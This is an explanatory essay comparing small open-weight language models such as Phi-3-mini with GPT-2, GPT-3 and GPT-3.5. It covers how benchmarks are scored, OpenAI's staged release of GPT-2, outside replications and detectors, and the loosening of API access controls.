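# Small open language models that outscored GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, and what this says about withholding models

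## How language models of different sizes are compared

In 2024 Microsoft released Phi-3-mini, a language model small enough to run on a phone without an internet connection. According to Microsoft's *Phi-3 Technical Report* (2024), it has 3.8 billion parameters, takes up about 1.8 gigabytes on an iPhone 14, and scores close to GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model behind the original ChatGPT, on a range of standard tests. Five years earlier, OpenAI had withheld the largest version of GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion parameters, for nine months because it feared people would misuse it. By 2024 anyone could download a model about two and a half times as large, with scores close to those of GPT-3.5, which OpenAI offered only through its own servers.

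The implications of this for withholding models depend first on what "came near" means, and explaining that requires some background on the models and tests.

### Parameters, tokens and training

A language model takes a stretch of text and computes how likely each possible next token is. A token is a word, part of a word or a single character, and Phi-3-mini has a vocabulary of 32,064 of them. To generate text, a program repeatedly runs the model, picks one of the likelier tokens and adds it to the text.

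Parameters are the numbers inside the model that determine these probabilities. Training adjusts them gradually until the model predicts its training text well. More parameters let a model store more facts and patterns but make it more expensive to run. At 16 bits each, a common precision, Phi-3-mini's 3.8 billion parameters fill 7.6 gigabytes. Microsoft got the model onto a phone by rounding them to 4 bits each. GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, has 175 billion parameters and would need almost 90 gigabytes even after the same rounding. "Small" below means up to about 10 billion parameters. It refers only to parameter count, not to the amount of training text, which for Phi-3-mini was 3.3 trillion tokens.

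Training on raw text produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives, so it may well follow a question with more questions. Developers usually train it further on example conversations to produce an instruction-tuned model, which responds to requests. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) compared LLaMA-13B, a base model from Meta, with Vicuna-13B, which they had made by training LLaMA-13B further. When they asked for three examples of how the Federal Reserve's bond purchases affect daily life, LLaMA-13B wrote three variations on "increasing the money supply", while Vicuna-13B explained the effects on interest rates, inflation and employment.

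This further training can require very little data. Training on about 3,000 conversations raised a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA's score on a test of conversation from 2.74 to 5.95 out of 10, though its score on MMLU, a test of knowledge, rose only from 35.2% to 37.3%. Comparing the original GPT-3, a base model, with a tuned small model from 2024 therefore mixes the effect of tuning with differences between the underlying models, and the tuning may account for much of what a user notices.

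### Open weights and API-only access

A developer can let other people use a model in two ways. It can publish the model's parameters, also called weights, for download, in which case the model has open weights. Or it can keep the weights private and let people send text to the model and receive replies through a connection to its servers, called an API. A model available only this way is API-only. With an API, the developer can see requests, refuse some of them, ban users or shut off the model.

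None of this works once the weights are released. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) defines open models by the wide availability of their weights and calls releasing them irreversible. Deleting the original does not affect the copies on other people's computers. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that the developer also has no central point from which to observe use. Anyone who has the weights can switch off the filters that came with the model or retrain it to stop refusing. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) mentions thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. Its example of a release that nobody can reverse is gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with over 3 million downloads a month.

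A developer that releases a model only through an API can't take back text the model has already written, but it can shut the model off to prevent further misuse. It gives up that option if it publishes the weights.

### What the common tests measure

Four tests come up again and again in claims that a small model has caught up with a large one.

MMLU is the most prominent benchmark. For *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues had students collect 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law, many of them from practice exams. Each question has four options, and the score is the percentage of right answers, so guessing earns about 25%. Online workers without special training got 34.5%, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimated, partly by educated guess, that experts would get 89.8%. The 1.5-billion-parameter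 GPT-2 reached 32.4%, and only after extra training on multiple-choice questions, while the largest GPT-3 reached 43.9%. MMLU mostly measures knowledge a model picked up in training, along with some problem solving. It doesn't test writing, because the model only has to give the letter of the option it chooses.

GSM8K consists of about 8,500 school word problems, of which Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, set aside about 1,000 for testing. The problems take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. In a typical one, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people, so each person gets six. Only the final number is graded, so a model can reason badly and still be marked correct. Even so, writing out the steps helped a 6-billion-parameter model that Cobbe and colleagues had trained on such problems,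 which solved 20.6% of them with written steps and 5.2% without.

"Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems" extrapolated from the trend across GPT-3 models of different sizes to estimate that a model would need 10<sup>16</sup> parameters to score 80% after training on the paper's problems. The paper described this extrapolation as naive. Phi-3-mini scores 82.5% with less than a millionth as many parameters, but Microsoft trained it very differently, whereas the estimate assumed a fixed training method.

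For programming the usual test is HumanEval, which Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, wrote by hand so that the solutions would not already be on the internet. It has 164 problems. The model sees the first line of a Python function and a description of what the function should do, and writes the rest. A solution counts if it passes a set of automatic checks, 7.7 per problem on average. Because a model can try several times, results come as pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts works. If a model makes *n* attempts at a problem and *c* of them are correct, the estimate for that problem is

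$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

and the score is the average over all problems. With 20 correct attempts out of 200, pass@1 is 10% but pass@10 is about 66%. Codex, OpenAI's 12-billion-parameter model for code, solved 28.8% of HumanEval with one attempt and 70.2% with a hundred, so two HumanEval figures are comparable only at the same *k*. The checks are also rather lenient. When the researchers behind *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) added more of them, scores fell by up to 19.3% on pass@1 and 28.9% on pass@100.

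MT-Bench, from Zheng and colleagues, is the only one of the four that tests open-ended writing. It has 80 questions, each with a follow-up, such as writing a travel blog post about Hawaii and then rewriting it with every sentence starting with the letter A. GPT-4, a stronger OpenAI model, marks each of the 160 replies out of 10, and the score is the average. GPT-4's preferences between pairs of answers matched those of human experts in 85% of cases, leaving out ties, while the experts agreed with each other in 81%. GPT-4 is less reliable at marking mathematics, and in one trial with a standard prompt it accepted a wrong solution as correct 14 times out of 20. The same researchers set up Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between two anonymous answers.

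Phi-3-mini scores 8.38 on MT-Bench and GPT-3.5 scores 8.35. Over 160 replies, the difference is about five marks out of 1,600, so the two models are effectively tied.

### How the same model gets different scores

Even on a fixed set of questions, a score depends on how the tester presents the question and reads the answer. Take an invented question in the style of MMLU:

> Which gas makes up most of Earth's atmosphere? A. Oxygen B. Carbon dioxide C. Nitrogen D. Argon. Answer:

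A base model must continue this with a token. Suppose it assigns the following probabilities, which are also invented. For the right-hand column, the tester first showed the model five other questions with solutions that each end in a single letter.

| Next token | No worked examples | Five worked examples |
|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen | 40% | 3% |
| C | 8% | 70% |
| A | 5% | 15% |
| B or D, together | 4% | 10% |
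| All other tokens, together | 43% | 2% |

Hendrycks and colleagues count the most likely of the four letters as the model's answer, which makes the model right in both columns. Another common method is to let the model write its most likely token and check whether it is the correct letter. Without worked examples, the model then writes "Nitrogen", which is true but gets no credit. With five examples, it follows their pattern and gets credit for writing "C", although its knowledge of the atmosphere is the same.

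In practice, the choice of scoring program can change a model's MMLU score by about 15 points. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* reports that Meta's LLaMA-65B got 63.6% when the program compared the probabilities of the answer letters, 63.7% when it checked the letter the model wrote, and 48.8% when it compared the probabilities of the full answers, letter and text together. LLaMA-65B beat Falcon-40B under the first two programs but fell behind it under the third. Scores also depend on the number of worked examples in the prompt, and the largest GPT-3 rose from about 37.7% with none to 43.9% with five.

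Instruction-tuned models pose a different problem because they tend to reply in sentences. In *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, Mai and Liang (2024) had to instruct Anthropic's Claude 3 to answer with a single letter. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that testers usually score base models by probabilities and tuned models by what they write, and that a reply in the wrong format normally counts as wrong. A low score can therefore result from incorrect answers or from replies in the wrong format.

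Small models seem especially sensitive to how a benchmark is set up and scored. In *When Benchmarks are Targets*, Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024) changed details of MMLU such as the order of the answer options or the symbols in front of them. Models moved by up to eight places in a ranking of eleven, mostly among the small and medium-sized ones. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) changed only the order of five worked examples, and the MMLU score of Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, varied from 35.8% to 69.8%. The exact range deserves some caution because it comes from one test of five orderings in a self-published book. In a simpler experiment, Verma kept one set of GSM8K replies and changed only the rule for finding the final number in them, and the score varied from 54.6% to 90.4%.

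When Mai and Liang re-ran MMLU on 25 models with one standard procedure, most scores were within two or three points of what the developers had reported, and the largest gap was five. So a lead of a few points means little if the two scores come from different publications. Scores from a single procedure are better evidence. Microsoft did test Phi-3-mini and GPT-3.5 with the same procedure, though it was Microsoft's own. Microsoft reported that adding two hash marks before each question would have noticeably improved Phi-3-mini's results on many tests, but it left them out. No choice of procedure helps if the test questions were in the training data, a problem known as contamination.

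### Three meanings of "surpasses"

The claim that a small model surpasses a large one can mean at least three things, and the comparisons below keep them apart.

Outscoring another model can mean scoring higher on a single test. Phi-3-mini beats GPT-3.5 on GSM8K, 82.5% to 78.1%, but scores lower on MMLU, 68.8% to 71.4%. This kind of claim is the easiest to establish and to cherry-pick, since a model that is slightly worse overall will usually score higher on at least one test.

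"Outscored" can mean a higher average over many tests. Microsoft's average of twenty tests puts GPT-3.5 ahead of Phi-3-mini, 72.8 to 69.7, although Phi-3-mini scores higher on five of them. An average is harder to cherry-pick than a single score, but someone still has to choose the tests, and a plain average gives common sense the same weight as medicine or programming.

A smaller model can be more useful than a larger one for a particular task. Chen and colleagues found that a Codex model with 300 million parameters solved 13.2% of the programming problems in HumanEval, while a general GPT model forty times its size solved none. The same model can also be much more competitive at one task than at another. In Zheng and colleagues' comparisons, Vicuna-13B won 39.7% of its contests in writing, against 50.9% for GPT-3.5, but only 18.0% in mathematics, against 63.8%.

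Usefulness is the meaning that matters most for withholding, because the fear was always about particular uses, but the four tests measure it least well. None of them measures how well a model writes propaganda or fraudulent emails, and none accounts for access. Someone who wants ten thousand fake product reviews needs fluent text, a low cost per review and access that nobody can cut off, so a weaker model with open weights may well be more useful to them than a stronger one available only through an API.

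## GPT-2 and the nine months its largest version was withheld

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. It was a base model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. To filter out low-quality pages, OpenAI used only pages whose links on Reddit had earned at least three points of "karma", Reddit's tally of other users' approval.

GPT-2 could continue an opening sentence or two in the same style for a page or more. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the model wrote reasonable text about half the time on subjects common in its training data, such as Brexit or Miley Cyrus, but could do badly on technical ones. It also repeated itself, changed the subject abruptly and sometimes described fires burning under water.

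### What OpenAI kept back

Along with the announcement, OpenAI published a technical paper, the code for generating text and a much smaller version of the model, with 124 million parameters. It kept back the weights of the larger versions, the dataset and the training code. (OpenAI at first gave the sizes of the three smaller versions as 117, 345 and 762 million parameters, and later as 124, 355 and 774 million.)

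OpenAI named four possible malicious uses: writing misleading news articles, impersonating people online, automating abusive or fake posts on social media, and automating spam and phishing. People were already doing all four by hand, so the worry was mainly that GPT-2 would make them cheaper. For example, after OpenAI trained GPT-2 further on Amazon reviews, the model could write a review for a given star rating and product category.

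OpenAI initially withheld the largest version of GPT-2, citing "concerns about malicious applications". It called the decision an experiment and wrote that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". It acknowledged that some researchers could already reproduce the model, but hoped that limiting how many groups could do so at first would give the field time to discuss what such systems might lead to. Releasing the model nine months later doesn't contradict that reasoning. People often say that OpenAI considered GPT-2 "too dangerous to release", but this is a much stronger claim, and the phrase does not appear in the announcement. The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* uses it to describe the media coverage that followed.

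Reactions to the decision split roughly by profession. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, recalled that many machine-learning researchers saw it as a bid for publicity that harmed academic openness, since nobody outside OpenAI could check the results. People in AI policy mostly welcomed the attempt to start discussing publication norms, even if GPT-2 itself was not especially risky.

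### Staged release and the use of size as a measure of risk

In February OpenAI promised only to discuss its release strategy again in six months. By May it had a plan called staged release, under which it would publish GPT-2's versions from smallest to largest and study the effects between releases.

| Date in 2019 | Version released | Published with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | Technical paper and code for generating text |
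| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four versions, part of the training dataset, a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | A first report on social impacts, a template contract for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | An updated report, a stronger detector |

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's main report on the process, explained that OpenAI had not released all four models at once because larger models tend to generate coherent text more reliably. OpenAI therefore ordered the releases by parameter count, on the assumption that larger models were riskier. At each stage the question was how much more harm the next size up could do than the one people already had.

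In May, OpenAI judged that the 355-million-parameter version carried a higher risk of misuse than the 124-million version but a substantially lower risk than the full model. It also believed that many other groups could already train something as capable, so withholding this version would achieve little. It considered, among other things, how easily different users could get coherent text out of each size, how much human effort that took, when others were likely to publish similar models, and how much demand there was for legitimate uses. OpenAI did not quantify any of these factors and said it was still uncertain about some.

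Other developers also used model size to decide what to release. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington built Grover, a model in the style of GPT-2 for generating and detecting fake news, and initially kept its large versions private. In August the start-up AI21 Labs released only a 345-million-parameter version of its text generator, HAIM. OpenAI reported at the time that AI21 described this version as equivalent in size to the public versions of Grover and GPT-2. AI21 was therefore justifying the release by citing the size of other developers' models, which might behave quite differently from its own.

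Size is a reasonable guide within one family, where the versions share their data and training method. It is much less reliable across families. Solaiman and colleagues wrote that it was unclear how to compare two models' potential for misuse, especially once people could train them further. Grover wrote believable news more reliably than GPT-2 because of its training data, while GPT-2's broader data might have made it easier to misuse in other ways.

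A staged release also fails if the weights get out early. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) gives the example of Stable Diffusion, an image generator that Stability AI first offered through hosted access in 2022. Someone leaked the weights 12 days later. OpenAI kept GPT-2's largest version private for all nine months, even though it had shared the model with outside researchers.

### What the partner studies found

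OpenAI gave four research organisations access to the larger versions of GPT-2 under a legal agreement. The template for this agreement required partners to send OpenAI an update every four weeks and a copy of any paper 30 days before submission. OpenAI could refuse permission to publish only on safety grounds. Two of the partnerships produced most of the evidence that OpenAI cited when it released the full model.

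Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain of the group Politiwatch tested how credible people found GPT-2's news stories. In their early experiments, a person picked out the best samples. OpenAI reported in August that 72% of one group of readers judged such articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. In the same post, OpenAI released the 774-million-parameter version and said that results like these made it more cautious about releasing language models.

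The later Cornell study, which Solaiman and colleagues included as an appendix, removed the human editor. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three larger versions, all starting from the first sentence of a *New York Times* article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. A program removed advertisements and similar stray text. For each version, 200 people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk read one story each and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was, from 1 to 4. Kreps and McCain added up the three ratings and converted the total to a 1-to-10 scale.

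The average score was 6.07 for the 355-million version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the full model. Only the first increase was statistically significant. If the rescaling was linear, the second increase, 0.19, is equivalent to one reader in five raising one of their three ratings by one point. The full model's best stories did slightly better, with 19 readers giving it top marks on all three questions, compared with 14 for the 774-million version.

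OpenAI wrote in November that the small increase made it more inclined to release the full model, since the 774-million-parameter version was already public. This reasoning is sensible, but the study was modest. It covered one news topic, and the surveys ran one after another, so the groups of readers may have differed. Kreps and McCain expected the second gap to become significant with more respondents. They also gave no score for a real article on this scale, so readers can infer little from 6.91 about how close GPT-2 came to human journalism.

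I think the readers' comments are more worrying than the averages.

Many people noticed errors but explained them away because the story as a whole seemed plausible. Some suspected "fake news", but nobody suggested in their written answers that the author was not human. One story from the 355-million-parameter version was hard to believe because it described two long nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea.

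The other partner was the Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism at the Middlebury Institute. Its researchers collected texts from four ideologies, including manifestos by white-supremacist mass shooters and speeches by the leader of the Islamic State, and fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-2 on each ideology's texts. They had each copy complete the phrase "The greatest danger facing the world today is", then repeatedly fed the last sentence of its output back in to build a longer passage. They made about 50 passages per ideology.

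The passages took on the vocabulary of their sources. When the researchers had an algorithm sort them into four topics by their words, the ideologies formed clear clusters. There were lapses, such as a passage from the white-supremacist copy that argued against imperialism and Christianity before returning to attacks on Islam. The experiment shows that a group with a small collection of texts could get GPT-2 to produce propaganda in the group's own vocabulary. The tests measured word choice, so they don't show that the propaganda would persuade anyone. The experiment also didn't compare versions of different sizes, so it has little bearing on whether the 1.5-billion-parameter version was riskier than the 774-million one.

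### Detection and signs of misuse

If software could reliably recognise GPT-2's text, platforms could filter it and releasing the model would matter less. OpenAI trained a detector based on the language model RoBERTa. Solaiman and colleagues reported that it identified the full model's output with about 95% accuracy when tested on long passages of 510 tokens, half from GPT-2 and half from web pages. Accuracy passed 90% only when passages reached around 70 English words, which is longer than many reviews and social media posts.

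Even a detector with 95% accuracy raises mostly false alarms when machines wrote few of the posts. Suppose a platform receives a million posts, machines wrote 1% of them, and the detector correctly classifies 95% of each kind. It catches 9,500 of the 10,000 machine-written posts but also flags 49,500 of the 990,000 that people wrote, so about five in six flagged posts are false alarms. OpenAI had estimated in August that a working system would need 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy.

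Text from larger models was also harder to detect. A simpler OpenAI detector, based on word and word-pair frequencies, correctly classified 88% of texts for the 124-million-parameter version and 74% for the full model, where guessing would give 50%. Further training of the generator made its text harder to detect. The Middlebury researchers found that Grover's detector missed most of the text from their extremist copies, though it almost never flagged human writing as machine-generated. They pointed out that the detector still had some value, since an account with even one or two flagged posts in a hundred would deserve a closer look.

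OpenAI looked for misuse by monitoring public forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate campaigns. Solaiman and colleagues reported some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, most of it following the press coverage in February and dying down by mid-May. The people involved showed little technical understanding, and OpenAI found no code for carrying out their ideas. In November OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

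This evidence has two gaps. As OpenAI acknowledged, competent criminals and intelligence services have no reason to discuss their plans on public forums. The monitoring also took place while the public had only the smaller versions, and had the 774-million-parameter one for only about three months. It could show that those versions had caused little visible trouble, but nobody could yet observe what people would do with the full model.

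OpenAI said it was also releasing the rest because it had seen plenty of legitimate use, including grammar correction, code completion and text adventure games.

### The replications

Other groups replicated GPT-2 while OpenAI was studying it. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five of these groups, though nobody had yet published a full-size version.

Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, made the best-known attempt to replicate GPT-2. In June he announced that he had trained a copy with 1.5 billion parameters and planned to publish it in defiance of OpenAI's policy. He had trained it for about a week on a cluster of Google's TPU chips that was more powerful than OpenAI's own machine. In *Addendum: Evaluation of My Model* (2019), he then reported that the copy was far weaker than the original.

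The comparison used perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text. If a model assigns probability *p<sub>i</sub>* to the *i*-th of *N* tokens that actually occur, its perplexity is

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens, so lower is better. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, GPT-2 had a perplexity of 8.63 and Leahy's copy had 109.47. On two other collections of text, GPT-2 had 18.67 and 36.51, while the copy had 43.79 and 202.29. Leahy did not notice the gap at first because he had made mistakes in his evaluation, such as letting training text into the test set.

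He thought his copy was probably less dangerous than the 124-million-parameter version OpenAI had released on the first day. His model had about as many parameters as the one OpenAI was withholding, but it was no more capable than the smallest version. This is a serious problem for using size to measure risk. A model with fewer parameters can also turn out to be more capable than a larger one.

Leahy decided not to publish after talking with OpenAI and other researchers. He reasoned that someone might save computing time by starting from his copy to make a better one, and that releasing it would undercut what he now wanted to say about cooperation.

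In August 2019, shortly after OpenAI released the 774-million-parameter version, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues at Brown University published the weights of *OpenGPT-2*, their own 1.5-billion-parameter replication, along with a web page where anyone could generate text with it. They argued that OpenAI's strategy depended on such models being difficult to replicate, and released theirs partly to show that this wasn't so. The public therefore had a model similar to OpenAI's largest about six months into the nine that OpenAI withheld it.

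By then GPT-2 was no longer the largest language model either. In August Nvidia trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times the size of the one OpenAI was holding back. In November OpenAI acknowledged that others had released larger language models since its own August release. It said it had kept to its schedule anyway, to give the field a complete example of a staged release. Solaiman and colleagues conceded that secrecy was no longer a valid strategy for GPT-2, because OpenAI had described the model and motivated people could rebuild it.

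### Why MMLU says little about GPT-2

Showing how far later models have overtaken GPT-2 is hard because MMLU, the most common benchmark, can barely measure models this weak. GPT-2 scored 32.4%, while the smaller GPT-3 models, with 2.7, 6.7 and 13 billion parameters, scored 25.9%, 24.9% and 26.0%, no better than guessing. Taken at face value, these scores put GPT-2 ahead of a GPT-3 model eight times its size.

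The explanation is GPT-2's extra training, which included 1,825 questions that Hendrycks and colleagues had set aside from MMLU. The GPT-3 models got at most five worked examples in the prompt. Training on the question format can make up for a large difference in size. UnifiedQA, a question-answering model with only 60 million parameters, scored about 29.3%. Without the extra training, GPT-2 would probably have scored at chance too.

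The floor of 25% also compresses the scale. To see how much a score exceeds guessing, one can rescale it:

$$\text{rescaled score} = \frac{\text{accuracy} - \text{guessing rate}}{1 - \text{guessing rate}}$$

For GPT-2 this gives about 0.10, as if the model knew the answer to one question in ten and guessed the rest. For Phi-3-mini, which scored 68.8%, it gives 0.58. Phi-3-mini is clearly better, but MMLU can't rank models near GPT-2's level, and it doesn't measure what impressed people about GPT-2, its ability to write a coherent page.

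### What it costs to match GPT-2 today

A better measure for weak models is CORE, which averages 22 tests after rescaling each in the way just described. GPT-2 scores 0.256525, about a quarter of the way from guessing to a perfect score. Andrej Karpathy, a former director of AI at Tesla, uses this as the score to beat in nanochat, his open-source project for training small chatbots. According to nanochat's *Leaderboard*, entries compete to exceed that score in the least time on one machine with eight Nvidia H100 chips.

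Karpathy estimates that OpenAI's original training run took 168 hours on 32 TPU chips, which at $8 per chip and hour comes to about $43,000. His reproductions since 2024 have brought that down quickly:

| Date | Project | Level matched | Hours | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI's original run | Full GPT-2 | 168 | $43,000 |
| May 2024 | llm.c | 124-million version | 1.5 | $20 |
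| July 2024 | llm.c | Full GPT-2 | 24 | $672 |
| October 2025 | nanochat | Slightly above full GPT-2 | 12 | $288 |
| January 2026 | nanochat | Above GPT-2's CORE score | 3.04 | $73 |
| March 2026 | nanochat | Above GPT-2's CORE score | 1.65 | $40 |

The 2024 figures are for llm.c, an earlier Karpathy project that trains GPT-2 with a few thousand lines of code. Simon Willison noted the $20 run on his blog, and Tom's Hardware's *Former Tesla AI Director reproduces GPT-2 in 24 hours for only $672* covered the full-size run. Willison's *nanochat* gave a rental price of about $24 an hour for nanochat's first version, and the October 2025 and March 2026 costs are that price multiplied by the training time. Willison (2026) also quoted Karpathy's account of the $73 run. The time of 1.65 hours comes from RepoPilot, a site that summarises software projects, which dates it to 14 March.

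The cost fell from $43,000 to $73 in seven years, a reduction of about 600 times, or roughly 2.5 times a year. In *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100*, Karpathy credits better chips, software, training algorithms and data, and suspects that larger reductions are possible. Some of the latest gains came from "autoresearch", in which an AI agent looks for improvements by itself. METR (2026), an organisation that measures AI capabilities, cites these speedups as anecdotal evidence that agents can contribute to AI research.

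These costs cover only renting the machines for one successful run, not the experiments that preceded it, in either 2019 or 2026. A model that matches GPT-2 on 22 tests also may not match it in everything else. The skill required may have fallen more than the cost. Leahy had more computing power than OpenAI but produced a much weaker model, because he had to guess at training details that OpenAI had not published. Anyone trying to match GPT-2 in 2026 can download a script with all of those settings already worked out.

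## GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, offered only through an API

GPT-3 had more than a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2. On 11 June 2020, OpenAI opened an API through which approved customers could send GPT-3 a text and receive a continuation. OpenAI did not repeat GPT-2's staged release, and it has never published GPT-3's weights.

### OpenAI's three reasons

In its launch announcement, OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for choosing an API over open weights. First, selling access would help pay for its research, safety and policy work. Second, the models were so large that few organisations except large companies had the expertise and money to run them, and OpenAI hoped that hosting them would make them available to smaller businesses.

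The third reason was misuse. OpenAI wrote that it could not easily predict what people would do with its models, so it felt "inherently safer" to widen access gradually than to publish weights and be unable to adjust access later. OpenAI had tried to estimate the harm before each GPT-2 release, whereas an API allowed it to watch how people used the model and step in.

The first and third reasons are both grounds for keeping the weights private. A company interested only in revenue would have done the same, so the decision alone is little evidence of how much the fear of misuse counted. In September 2020, OpenAI also licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for use in Microsoft's products, while everyone else continued to use the API (OpenAI, 2020).

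### How the controls loosened

The API began as a private beta, which The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020) described as free for two months. Early users included Reddit, the flashcard company Quizlet and researchers at the Middlebury Institute, who had worked on GPT-2.

Developers with API access still needed OpenAI's approval to launch a product. OpenAI reviewed each proposed application, asking who would use it, how risky it was and how open-ended. It called an application open-ended if people could generate large amounts of text from any prompt, and considered this kind especially easy to misuse. Developers could make an application safer by having a person check the output, filtering it, or limiting its length and subject. OpenAI said it would cut off anyone who used the API for harassment, spam, radicalisation or astroturfing (faking grassroots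 support). According to the changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), the company specified in February 2021 that it did not allow tools for generating tweets or Instagram posts.

Over the next two years OpenAI dropped most of the checks it made in advance:

| Date | Who could use the API, and how |
|---|---|
| June 2020 | Approved customers only, with a review before any product launched |
| November 2021 | Any developer in a supported country, still with a review before launch |
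| 25 October 2022 | Developers submitted a product for review but no longer had to wait for approval |
| 9 November 2022 | Developers no longer had to register their products |

OpenAI removed the waiting list in November 2021 and said that progress on its safeguards had made this possible (OpenAI, 2021). These safeguards included a free content filter and models that followed instructions better. OpenAI also published a list of banned content, such as political campaigning, fraud and malware. It banned adult content partly because its systems could not reliably separate harmful material from acceptable material.

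OpenAI typically responded to review requests within two business days, with an approval, a request for more information or a refusal. A later version of the form let developers launch as soon as they had submitted it, provided that the product followed OpenAI's policies and sent the company an identifier for each end user. From November 2022, OpenAI relied on both automated and manual monitoring to find violations.

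ChatGPT opened to the public three weeks later. It was a very open-ended application, since anyone with an account could ask for almost any text, although OpenAI had trained it to refuse some requests. By then OpenAI controlled misuse mainly by monitoring and banning people who already had access.

OpenAI did use its power to cut off users. In a comment to the US government, OpenAI (2024) reported that it and Microsoft had found and disrupted state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It argued that this would have been impossible if the hackers had been running the models on their own machines. OpenAI could not have cut them off in that case, but the comment did not establish how much the models had helped the hackers, or whether they moved to another model.

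### GPT-3.5 is a series of models

OpenAI used the name GPT-3.5 for a series of models that it trained on text and code from before the last quarter of 2021. The names are confusing. The model text-davinci-001 belongs to GPT-3, whereas text-davinci-002 belongs to GPT-3.5. These are the main versions, with the shutdown dates from OpenAI's *Deprecations*:

| Version | Description | Released | Shut down |
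|---|---|---|---|
| code-davinci-002 | Base model, suited to completing code | 2022 | March 2023, though OpenAI also lists January 2024 |
| text-davinci-002 | The same model, tuned to follow instructions | 2022 | 4 January 2024 |
| text-davinci-003 | An improved text-davinci-002 | November 2022 | 4 January 2024 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 | Tuned for conversation | March 2023 | 13 September 2024 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-0613 | Could also call other software | June 2023 | 13 September 2024 |
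| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Accepted longer texts, of about 16,000 tokens | November 2023 | 28 September 2026 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-0125 | The last version | January 2024 | 23 October 2026 |

The four digits give the month and day of each version. Developers could also request plain "gpt-3.5-turbo", and OpenAI would supply whichever version was current. Scores reported for gpt-3.5-turbo in April 2023 and April 2024 therefore come from different models, and a claim that a small model beats GPT-3.5 means little without the version.

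OpenAI has not disclosed how many parameters any of these models had. Prices are weak evidence of their size. OpenAI charged $20 per million tokens for text-davinci-003, the same as for the original GPT-3, but only $1.50 to $2 for gpt-3.5-turbo-0613. Much smaller turbo models could explain this drop of at least ten times, but OpenAI could also have found cheaper ways to run a large model or accepted a lower profit. Nobody outside the company can say with confidence how many times smaller a given open model is than GPT-3.5.

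Outsiders also cannot repeat old tests. OpenAI shut down the original GPT-3 on 4 January 2024, together with the text-davinci models, and directed users to newly named replacements. It has also shut down GPT-3.5, and its later list of upcoming shutdowns no longer includes any version of that model. Comparisons with either system now depend on scores recorded while it was running.

### Open models as large as GPT-3

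Other developers first caught up with GPT-3 by building models of the same size. In May 2022 Meta announced OPT-175B, which also had 175 billion parameters and largely copied GPT-3's settings. Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) objected in *OPT* that people with only API access to a model could not examine its weights, which made it hard to work out why the model was biased or produced toxic text.

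Meta published the smaller versions of OPT, up to 66 billion parameters, but gave out the weights of OPT-175B only on request, to researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry laboratories.

Training the model took 992 Nvidia A100 chips. Over two months, hardware failures forced the team to restart the run by hand at least 35 times and take more than 100 machines out of service for checks. This supports OpenAI's second reason, at least for 2022. GPT-3's 175 billion parameters fill 350 gigabytes at 16 bits each, so even someone with free weights would need five chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to load a model of that size.

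Without worked examples in the prompt, OPT-175B roughly matched GPT-3 on ten of 16 standard language tests and did worse on three. With examples, it did worse on average. Some of the difference may have come from the testing, because Zhang and colleagues could not reproduce GPT-3's published score on one reading test when they ran the model themselves through the API.

They had a similar problem with a test of hate speech detection. In the setting where both models did best, OPT-175B scored 0.81 and GPT-3 scored 0.67, where 1 is perfect. The team suspected that OPT-175B had learned from the unmoderated social media posts in its training data, but also that OpenAI might have added safety controls to the API that changed GPT-3's answers. They could not check for such controls from outside, because an API only lets researchers test the service, which may behave differently from the underlying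 model.

BigScience, an international research collaboration, developed the second open rival, BLOOM, which had 176 billion parameters. The team trained it on text in many languages using Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer. Anyone could download it under a licence that prohibited certain harmful uses, but the developers could only object to misuse on legal grounds and had no means of stopping it.

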